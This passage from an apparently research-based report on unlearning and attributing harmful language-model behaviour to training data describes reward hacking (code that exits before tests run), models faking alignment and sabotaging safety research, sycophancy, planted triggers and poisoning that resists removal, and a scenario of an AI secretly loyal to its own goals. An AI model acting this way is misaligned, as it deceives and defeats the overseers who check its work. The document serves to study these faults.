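3. They fine-tune a student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Students often picked up the teacher's preference. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in GPT-4o and models in the GPT-4.1 family, and less consistently in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues ran similar experiments on Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 lists in each dataset. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when trained and tested with its default system prompt, and in up to 97.9% with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT.

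Harmful traits can pass to a student in the same way. Askin and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues' students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher. Askin and colleagues then ran their own experiments with misaligned teachers and harmless prompts. They also tried a method in which the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied the probabilities it would have given to the student's words. Misalignment passed to the student more strongly this way than when the student copied the teacher's answers. They conclude that a developer who trains on another model's output has to check that model as well as the text it produced.

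Most of this research concerns preferences for animals, which are much simpler than harmful behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that such studies can't show whether the student has come to like owls or is just more likely to mention them.

### Why the student follows the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. Under suitable conditions, if a student starts from the same weights as the teacher and trains on the teacher's outputs, its weights will move in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's weights (as summarised by Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*).

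A simplified version of the argument shows why the subject of the data doesn't matter. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights. Suppose the teacher acquired its love of owls through a small change in its weights, Δ_T. Its output on any prompt x then changes by about J Δ_T, where the matrix J records how strongly each output depends on each weight at θ₀. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its output on x and the teacher's. With step size η, the change in the student's weights is

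Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T.

Multiplying the two changes together gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The product can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves at least partly in the same direction whenever the teacher's output on x has changed. This holds for every prompt, including a request for numbers. If the teacher's change was a small training step towards loving owls, the student's step also brings it closer to loving owls or leaves it where it was.

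As a toy example, suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at zero. Its liking for owls equals w₁, and its numerical output equals w₁ + w₂. The teacher is this model with w₁ raised to 0.1, so its output is also 0.1. The student starts with both weights at zero and is trained only to match that output. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises each to 0.05. The student now gives the same output as the teacher and has half of the teacher's liking for owls, although it was never trained on anything about owls.

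The two outputs may be connected differently in a model with different starting weights. If the student's numerical output were w₂ − w₁, the same training would raise w₂ to 0.05 and lower w₁ to −0.05, and the student's preference for owls would weaken. The theorem therefore assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights.

The theorem covers only small steps and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. It also assumes a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the teacher in the number experiments often has only an instruction in its prompt. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites a finding that such an instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector from the data. This helps to extend the explanation to prompted teachers.

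### Disputes about the shared base model

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independently chosen starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary, because without them the student cannot trace the numbers back to the same preference.

Tang and colleagues tested this with two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They trained thousands of students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unaltered models. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column gives the median rise in probability among those students.

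| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

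In every row, more students beat the controls than chance would explain. A shared starting point therefore isn't necessary, but the effect is usually far weaker without one. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. The advantage of a shared starting point mostly disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities included those for animal names, so the data were less clearly unrelated to the trait.

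Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They tested LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It never appeared in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the system prompt. The model that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt it had seen in training.

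Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect is not just an artifact of LoRA. But the effect depends on the prompt, which is a good reason not to assume that a chance remnant of one model's output will corrupt another.

### What a developer could find by looking

The researchers in all these experiments knew which data they had added. Without that data, they would have had the original model, which didn't show the behaviour. So each behaviour has source data, and ordinary retraining equivalence would give a good reference model once somebody had identified the right forget set.

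The wider standard fits less well, because it defines the full source set by what the examples show. None of the 6,000 programming answers praises Nazis or tells anyone to ignore chest pain, so the fine-tuning data contain no full source set to leave out. The reference model would therefore be just as misaligned. Triantafillou and colleagues could avoid this problem by defining the set to include every example that causes the behaviour, whatever its content. The developer would then need a way to identify those examples, because reading the data would not be enough.

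How well inspection works depends on the data. Wrong advice is easy to find. Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad career advice in equal parts and tested the mixture with WildGuard, an existing classifier for harmful text. Given a random bad answer and a random good one, it would rate the bad one as more harmful 99.98% of the time. A developer who screened all the training data this way would find the source of the harmful behaviour, but one who searched only for medical advice would miss it. A security scanner could find the insecure code, but it would be just as likely to flag the educational set.

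Reading the lists of numbers does not reveal the signal, but statistical tests might. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies. In Pythia models, these random lists still produced 40–92% of the transfer, so much of the signal lay in how often each number occurred. A developer could detect this by comparing the lists with lists from an unaltered model. But in OLMo models, the random lists produced only 5–36% of the transfer, and Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers sharply reduced the transfer in a version of GPT-4.1. In those models, the signal lies mostly in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt. A record of which model produced each dataset would be more reliable than statistical tests.

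Finding only some of the data that caused a harmful behaviour may achieve very little. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, training on a random 5% of the wrong career advice, about 295 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it. Deleting a random 95% of the bad examples before retraining would therefore not have reduced the misalignment. Goel and colleagues saw a less extreme version of this with poisoned images, where retraining didn't help until the developer had found at least 80% of them.

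Deletion can also remove data that is useful to the developer. Losing insecure code matters little, but losing sound code and correct reasoning written by a misaligned teacher would matter more. The problem is worst for refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on even ordinary, benign datasets can weaken them, and a 2025 study cited by Schreiber and Goldstein has since confirmed this. In that case, the harm comes from the same data that the developer wanted the model to learn from.

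A developer may not need to delete any training data to remove misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, although it was unrelated to the insecure code. This meets the behavioural standard, at least on the questions they asked, and they could have achieved it without knowing where the misalignment came from.

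### What would show that a behaviour has no source data

It would be a mistake to conclude from these experiments that some harmful behaviours have no source data. Any behaviour disappears if the developer deletes all the training data, so the claim needs a limit on how much may go. Let k be the largest number of examples that the developer could delete and still have a useful model. For a set T of training examples, let q(T) be the average rate of the behaviour in models retrained without T. The behaviour has no source data within this limit if

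q(T) > r for every set T of at most k examples,

where r is the rate that the developer would tolerate. The emergent misalignment experiments don't meet this condition for any k of 6,000 or more, because deleting the whole fine-tuning set brings the rate back to that of the original model.

Researchers cannot check the condition by trying every set, because there are about 10¹²⁴ ways to choose 50 examples from 6,000. But they can rule out many sets at once by training models on separate parts of the data. Paulo and colleagues divided their dataset of wrong career advice into ten equal parts and trained a model on each. Even the part they expected to matter least produced misalignment, though at a rate about 20 percentage points lower than a random tenth did. Deleting the other nine parts would therefore not have removed the behaviour. The dataset has no small source set of that kind, although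 the dataset as a whole is still a source.

The search would also have to cover pretraining. If Wang and colleagues are right about malicious characters, emergent misalignment requires both the insecure code and the pretraining texts from which the model learned those characters. Deleting either might prevent it. Askin and colleagues found some evidence for such a joint cause in a small model they pretrained on artificial sequences. When they put more misaligned examples into its pretraining data, later misalignment on a difficult task spread more widely. A similar test on a real language model would require pretraining it on text without villains, satire or toxic speech, then fine-tuning it on insecure code.

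To make a convincing case, researchers would need to start with a harmful behaviour that appeared in ordinary development, because a behaviour they produce by adding a dataset always has that dataset as a source. They would then need to delete the most likely causes from every stage of training, retrain, and still find the behaviour. They would also have to choose those causes by their measured effect on the model, because the experiments with code and numbers give no reason to expect the causes to resemble the behaviour.

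## Whether a behaviour can be traced to a set of training examples

The three views differ most over behaviours whose source nobody has found. Only the behavioural standard applies to these, so the usefulness of retraining equivalence for removing harmful behaviour depends on how often a developer can trace such behaviour to particular training examples.

### Poisoned data

The most favourable case is when an attacker has planted examples in the training data and the developer has found all of them. A model retrained without them is then the right target, because it is the model the developer meant to train. The planted examples serve no legitimate purpose, so deleting them removes nothing useful. All three views would normally count the retrained model as a success.

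Even so, that target is difficult to reach without retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. No method consistently matched retraining across the attacks, some of which lowered overall accuracy while others changed the model's predictions on inputs the attacker chose.

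In one test, 1,250 poisoned images, or 2.5% of the training data, lowered the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Retraining raised it to about 89%, and further training on the clean data raised it to 86.7%. Retraining only the last few layers lowered it to 43.3%, and gradient ascent reduced the classifier to random guessing. But further training typically failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs. Gradient ascent helped against such attacks on the image classifier but not on GPT-2.

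Pawelczyk and colleagues also tried a more sensitive check than ordinary membership inference. They added faint random noise to some training examples, recorded it, and tested whether the unlearned model's gradients still correlated with it. Most methods did well on ordinary membership inference, but none removed every trace of the noise. An auditor who relied on membership inference alone could have concluded that the methods had worked.

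Two explanations for why the effects of poisoning are hard to undo have been checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model's weights much farther than random clean examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. The movement is also nearly at right angles to the directions in which clean data pushes the weights, so further training on clean data does little to reverse it.

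*MUBox* (2025) also reports that success at removing known poison varies a great deal with the type of attack. In practice, the developer has usually found only some of the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) treats this as the main difference from privacy work, where the owner knows all the data to be forgotten. Its refinement of SSD, the method that shrinks selected weights, reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Goel and colleagues showed that retraining is a poor guide when only some of the poison has been found.

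### Two datasets, either of which is enough

Poisoning is a simple case because only one set of examples causes the fault. Two invented cases show what happens when causes overlap or combine.

Suppose the reckless assistant's fine-tuning data includes posts from two health forums, both full of reckless advice, and the assistant answers recklessly 40% of the time. If the developer removes one forum and retrains, the rate falls to 39%, whichever one it removes. If the developer removes both, the rate falls to 2%. Either forum alone is enough to produce nearly all of the reckless behaviour, so removing them one at a time makes each seem unimportant.

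If the developer names only one forum as the forget set, ordinary retraining equivalence sets a target of 39%. The wider standard of Triantafillou and colleagues gives the right target of 2%, because the full source set includes the reckless posts from both forums. The idea of a full source set still applies here, but removing one dataset at a time would not identify it. A developer with 20 suspect datasets would have to test up to 190 pairs to find these two, and if a third forum had the same effect, removing any pair would not reveal the source either.

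Real data often contains this kind of overlap. Georgiev, Park and colleagues point out that a model retrained without the Harry Potter books might still reproduce some of their plainer sentences, because it can learn similar ones from other books. Paulo and colleagues found that each of ten separate parts of the wrong career advice was enough to cause misalignment.

### Two datasets, both of which are needed

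Suppose an assistant is trained on two datasets, neither of which contains reckless advice. One consists of transcripts of calls to a minor-ailments line, in which a nurse correctly reassures people with colds and bruises. The other consists of short answers about cooking and travel, none of which asks the user a question. The assistant learns to reassure people briefly without asking about their symptoms, even when they have chest pain. It answers recklessly 40% of the time. Removing either dataset from training lowers the rate to 2%.

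The developer now has two candidate forget sets, each with its own reference model. The model retrained without the transcripts gives short answers but tells people with chest pain to go to hospital. The model retrained without the short answers is reassuring but asks enough questions to notice when something is wrong. Both are safe, but they behave differently in most other conversations. An unlearning method could not match both, and neither definition gives a reason to prefer one.

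The full source set works less well here than it did for the two forums. If it contains only examples that show the behaviour, it is empty, as it was for the insecure code, and the target stays at 40%. If it contains every example that contributes to the behaviour, it includes both datasets. Removing both would work, but the developer would lose two harmless, useful datasets when removing one would have been enough.

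The table compares the two cases. All figures except the first three rows are differences in percentage points.

| | Two forums | Nurse's transcripts and short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with both datasets | 40% | 40% |
| Rate without either one of them | 39% | 2% |
| Rate without both | 2% | 2% |
| Effect of removing one | 1 | 38 |
| Sum of the two separate effects | 2 | 76 |
| Effect of removing both | 38 | 38 |
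| Shapley value of each dataset | 19 | 19 |

The separate effects add up to far less than the combined effect in one case and twice the combined effect in the other. The Shapley value, a game-theory measure meant to divide credit fairly, averages a dataset's effect over every order in which the developer could have added the datasets. A forum adds 37 points if it comes first and 1 point if it comes second, for an average of 19. The nurse's transcripts add nothing if they come first and 38 points if they come second, which also averages 19. No single score per dataset can show that the developer has to delete both forums but only one of the other two datasets.

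### How training-data attribution works

Researchers use training-data attribution to find which training examples caused an output. The most direct method is to leave out one example, retrain and see what changes. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes both this method and Shapley values as computationally infeasible for language models because they require repeated retraining.

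Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z for a model with weights θ, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimise the average loss on n training examples. Let q be a reckless answer whose source the developer wants to find. Removing z and retraining would change the loss on q by approximately

(1/n) · ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The two gradients, ∇L(q, θ̂) and ∇L(z, θ̂), measure how the loss on each text changes as the weights change. The matrix H describes the curvature of the average loss, which determines how far the weights move when one example is removed. A positive result means removing z would make the reckless answer less likely, so z helped cause it.

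A model with a single weight shows that the estimate can be accurate for one example but not for a large group. Suppose training chooses the weight that minimises the average squared distance to ten numbers, five of which are 14 and five of which are −4. That weight is their average, 5. If the loss is half the squared distance, H equals 1, and the estimated effect of removing one 14 is (5 − 14)/10 = −0.9, close to the true effect of −1. For all five 14s, the estimates add up to −4.5, but removing them lowers the average to −4, a change of −9, which is twice the estimate.

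Influence functions are hard to apply to language models. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Their derivation also assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. Li and colleagues cite several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks.

Newer methods simplify the calculation. TracIn leaves out H and adds up the products of the two gradients at checkpoints saved during training, so an example scores highly if learning from it also made the reckless answer more likely. LESS applies a similar idea to a small trainable addition to the model and compresses the gradients. For datamodels, researchers instead train thousands of models on different subsets of the data and fit a linear formula that predicts behaviour from which examples were present. If the formula were fitted to all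 four combinations in each invented case, it would give every dataset a weight of 19, the same as its Shapley value.

Other methods compare activations, on the assumption that many behaviours correspond to directions in a model's internal activity and that a training example also pushes the model in some direction. These methods flag the examples whose directions are closest to that of the unwanted behaviour as its most likely causes.

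Training data attribution methods can rank the same examples differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) suggests that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supported their claim about the data. A ranking should therefore be checked, ideally by deleting the highest-ranked examples and retraining the model.

### Attempts to trace harmful behaviour

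To test attribution methods, Li and colleagues mixed a small number of harmful examples into ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 0.53% of test prompts after training on clean data and to all of them after training on the mixture. They then used each method to rank the training examples by their influence on the harmful answers.

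In the paper that introduced RepT, harmful examples made up 99.6% of the 100 training examples that RepT ranked highest on Llama 2, compared with 42.5% for LESS and 5.6% for classic influence functions. RepT compares examples by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the change in that state that would make the answer more likely. It did equally well on a hidden trigger planted in the data, where LESS found almost nothing.

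Finding planted examples is easier than finding the cause of a fault that arose by accident, because researchers know that a small, distinctive set exists. Researchers also score a method by how many planted examples it finds, which does not measure how much of the behaviour would remain after deleting them.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied an unintended fault in OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. After fine-tuning the model on example answers, the developers trained it with DPO on 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one preferred answer. The answers came from 20 other language models, and GPT-4o graded them. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. It still refused nearly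 all of the same requests without the added instruction, and before DPO it had refused nearly all of them with or without it.

Xiao and Aranguri found the behaviour without knowing what to look for. They compared the direction of the model's change on hundreds of real user prompts with the direction of hundreds of training pairs, then grouped similar ones. One group contained harmful prompts and training pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. They then collected 150 prompts that showed the behaviour, averaged their directions and ranked every training pair by similarity to that average.

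The rankings were checked by deleting the highest-ranked pairs and rerunning DPO from the checkpoint saved before that stage. The original model gave harmful answers in 7.63% of trials on 120 prompts that combined a harmful request with a harmless instruction. The table shows the rate after each deletion.

| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 deleted | 12,000 deleted | 30,000 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
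| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Directions of activity | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Toxicity, as rated by a language model | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |

Retraining confirmed that the selected pairs helped cause the behaviour. Deleting these 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of the behaviour by 63%, with no clear loss of performance in mathematics or following instructions. Reversing the preferences in the pairs instead cut the rate further, to 1.66%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 72.5% to 68.2%.

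The check also showed that when Xiao and Aranguri used gradients to choose the pairs, deleting 30,000 left nearly twice as much of the behaviour as deleting 12,000. A ranking alone would not have revealed this. They suggest that gradient scores become noisy for examples that differ more from the behaviour. Some of the extra pairs may also have taught the model to refuse. The random deletions changed the rate by up to 1 point, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

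Xiao and Aranguri got their best result by filtering the data according to which model had written each answer. Four of the 20 source models had supplied a disproportionate share of the suspect pairs. When the researchers deleted every pair whose preferred answer came from the four models that one version of their method identified, the rate fell to 1.17%. A developer who records which model wrote each answer may therefore find the source of a behaviour more easily than one who examines the answers individually. But this deletion did not quite remove the behaviour, and the researchers tested only one kind of fault in one family of models. Few other developers publish the data needed for such a test.

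### Behaviours learned from reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer can know exactly how a behaviour arose and still have no set of training examples to delete. If the rule that scores the model's answers has a loophole, the model may learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, it may write a program that exits before the tests meant to check it have run.

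In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming tasks with such loopholes, according to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). The models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to accept their developers' aims. Like the models trained on insecure code, they became broadly misaligned after narrow training, but nobody had given them a dataset of bad answers.

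Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B with 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions failed. The prompt contained hints about the loopholes. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They also scored higher on an average of ten measures of misalignment, some from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. As a control, Jose and Stastny trained models in the same environment with the loopholes closed, and these were less misaligned.

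The control shows why a forget set doesn't fit. Let A(P, R) be the model that results from training on problems P with scoring rule R. Retraining equivalence compares the unlearned model with A(P ∖ S, R), where the forget set S is a subset of the problems. But the problems are harmless, and the model could learn to exploit the loophole in R from any that remained. The developer wants A(P, R′), where R′ is a scoring rule without the loophole.

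The developer could instead delete the model's own dishonest answers. Suppose that early in training the model tries the trick in 1% of its attempts. If the developer deletes those answers and restarts training with the same scoring rule, the chance that the model tries the trick at least once in the next 400 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. The reward will then reinforce it as before. Training on the remaining old answers would avoid this, but that is a different procedure from the one that produced the original model.

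Most of the dishonest answers in the log would have had little influence on the model. Jose and Stastny used a training method that compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once the model cheats successfully in every answer in a group, the answers all score the same and the model stops learning from them. A log could therefore contain thousands of dishonest answers of which only the early ones affected the model.

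Even those early answers don't fully explain the misalignment. In another set of runs, Jose and Stastny added a sentence to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but they were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so this part of the result is less certain.

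Earlier training can change the outcome too. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, hoping this would have the same protective effect as the prompt. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking, but when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

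A further experiment used documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. The model reasoned that way much more often when it was trained on these documents and also learned to cheat, but not when it did only one of the two. This is a real counterpart to the nurse's transcripts and the short answers, although the result was a style of moral reasoning and not a harmful behaviour.

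OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a habit in the company's commercial models to a reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors because OpenAI had unknowingly given such metaphors high rewards while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. A feedback loop in training had spread the habit to the other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the reward. The habit was harmless, but a harmful one could spread in the same way.

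### Sycophancy in preference data

The scoring rule sometimes has its own training data. In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and its scores then guide the assistant's training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and that they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A developer could delete some of those choices, but it is difficult to tell which ones to delete.

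Suppose raters compare 20,000 pairs of answers in which one answer agrees with the user's opinion and the other doesn't, and they prefer the one that agrees 52% of the time. None of these choices has to be a mistake, because users are often right. A reward model fitted to the choices gives agreement a bonus of log(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. Reinforcement learning can magnify this small bonus. In the standard formula for reinforcement learning that limits how far a model drifts, a bonus b multiplies the odds of a kind of answer by e^(b/β), where β sets the strength of the limit. If β is 0.05, the odds rise nearly fivefold. An assistant that agreed with mistaken users 10% of the time before this training would do so about 35% of the time afterwards.

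Deleting 50 of the 10,400 pairs that favoured agreement would lower this figure to about 33%. Deleting all 10,400 would leave only the 9,600 pairs in which raters preferred disagreement, and the assistant would learn to contradict people. The wider definition appears to require deleting all 10,400 if the full source set contains every example that rewards agreement. To balance the data, the developer would have to delete 800 of the pairs that favoured agreement, but the behaviour comes from a slight lean in the whole collection, so there is no basis for choosing any particular 800.

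Attribution can still help when a developer has a smaller dataset to search. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on several datasets that cause emergent misalignment and tried to reduce its sycophancy by filtering the data. Methods based on directions in the model's activations worked better than influence functions on every dataset. But about 5% of the model's answers were already sycophantic before this fine-tuning, and examining the new data could not trace that sycophancy to its source.

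### Four kinds of cause

These cases suggest four kinds of cause, which differ in what retraining would show and whether it would give the developer a target model.

| Cause | What retraining would show | Model to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | Leaving out one identifiable set of examples removes the behaviour | The model retrained without that set |
| Diffuse | Leaving out any small set changes little | None, unless the developer can give up much of the data |
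| Jointly caused | Leaving out any one of several sets removes the behaviour | One for each of those sets |
| Reward-caused | The behaviour returns while the scoring rule stays the same | The model trained with a corrected rule |

A developer can trace a behaviour to poisoned data, or to the two forums once it has found both. If there were hundreds of such forums, the cause would be spread across all of them. A behaviour can also have more than one kind of cause. The goblin habit, for example, began with one reward and then spread through later training.

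The developer of the reckless assistant can't tell from its answers which kind of cause produced them. Testing the checkpoints saved before and after each stage of training would at least show the stage in which the advice first appeared. Xiao and Aranguri compared checkpoints this way, which narrowed their search from all of the model's training data to 378,341 pairs.

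## Whether the retrained model is a harmless and well-defined target

Suppose the developer of the reckless assistant has traced the advice to a set of training texts and can retrain without them. Under retraining equivalence, the retrained model is the target. It is a good target only if it behaves well, which the developer cannot assume. "Retrained without those texts" must also describe a single target, or two evaluators could reach opposite verdicts on the same unlearned model.

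Pretraining a language model just to see how it turns out is expensive, but several groups have done it on a small scale.

### Leaving out toxic posts

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same roughly 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from C4, a collection of web text filtered to remove toxic material. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. They did two training runs for each mixture. If a developer's training data included the posts, the version trained without them is the reference model under the wider standard of Triantafillou and colleagues.

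Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about minority groups, and an automatic tool rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The table compares the model trained without 4chan posts to the one trained with 10% 4chan posts. Steering means pushing the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes.

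| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any treatment, leaving out the posts lowered toxicity by about 8 points. After every treatment, the model trained without them was more toxic than the model trained with them, slightly after fine-tuning and by a large margin after DPO. On a second set of 3,000 prompts, designed to provoke toxic text, the toxicity scores after DPO were 29.7 without the posts and 13.0 with them.

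Many developers use DPO or a similar method as a stage of training, so that stage is part of the training algorithm A. If a developer deleted the 4chan posts and repeated every stage, the toxicity score would therefore rise from 27.5 to 38.9. An unlearning method that matched this retrained model would have to make the original model more abusive.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores a concept it has rarely met. A network has to represent more features than it has separate directions for, so some directions overlap. For a feature i with direction vᵢ, of length 1, they define entanglement as the largest overlap with any other feature:

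Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|.

If toxicity shares a direction with something useful, a developer can't suppress one without damaging the other. In tiny networks that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a rare feature became much less entangled as its share of the data grew. The evidence from OLMo is weaker. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity recognised toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan posts, but only by about one percentage point on average. The improvement was greatest in the most informative parts of the network, which are the parts used for steering.

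The figures for strong steering overstate the advantage, because strong steering damaged the 4chan-trained model's general ability to predict text more than the other model's. Weak steering damaged both about equally. Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 automatically generated jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan-trained model and 46% against the other, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance. When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

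### Leaving out dangerous biology

Filtering worked much better for O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, who wanted a model without knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents, and their strictest filter dropped every training document containing at least two of those terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

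The filtered models were tested on the biology questions from WMDP. Anyone could score 46% on the four-choice version by always picking the longest answer, so the evaluation used only questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on other subjects did not noticeably suffer.

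The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing biology. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of it, over 10,000 steps, and they still resisted better than any model treated after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid Circuit Breaker, the method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful material, but it taught the filtered models no dangerous biology. The filtered models did answer questions about a relevant paper well when its abstract was in the prompt. If the developer can accept that weakness, the retrained model is a good target for this kind of knowledge.

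O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering pretraining data also works for propensities. They tested models from a 2025 study by Maini and colleagues, who had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing many examples of bad behaviour could still make them misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works better for precise knowledge, such as a fact about a virus, because few documents contain it and a model that has read none of them is unlikely to guess it. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests require no precise knowledge, so on this account a model can pick them up from almost anywhere.

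It fits the reckless assistant well. A model needs only ordinary phrases of reassurance to tell someone with chest pain to sleep it off, and no specialised fact that a filter could withhold. Those phrases appear in novels, text messages and sound advice about colds.

### Leaving out talk of misbehaving AI

Some evidence points the other way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on so much text about dangerous AI makes a model behave worse. They started with O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model and pretrained a second one after removing most discussion of AI, along with stories about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The filter removed 9.3% of the main pretraining data.

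Tice and colleagues then gave both models 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable course of action, and here the retrained model did behave better. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. On the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts, filtering reduced the share of unacceptable choices from 45% to 31%. On the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, the share fell from 40% to 22%.

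They also trained models on the unfiltered data plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced one of the article-based scenarios and chose badly. They trained other models on documents in which the AI chose well. All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of training on 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO. The table gives the share of unacceptable choices on the article-based scenarios when the prompt told the model that it was an AI.

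| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Documents about bad choices, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Documents about bad choices, in the last 9% | 67% | 47% |
| Documents about bad choices, in a short extra stage at the end | 74% | 48% |
| Documents about good choices, throughout | 9% | 12% |

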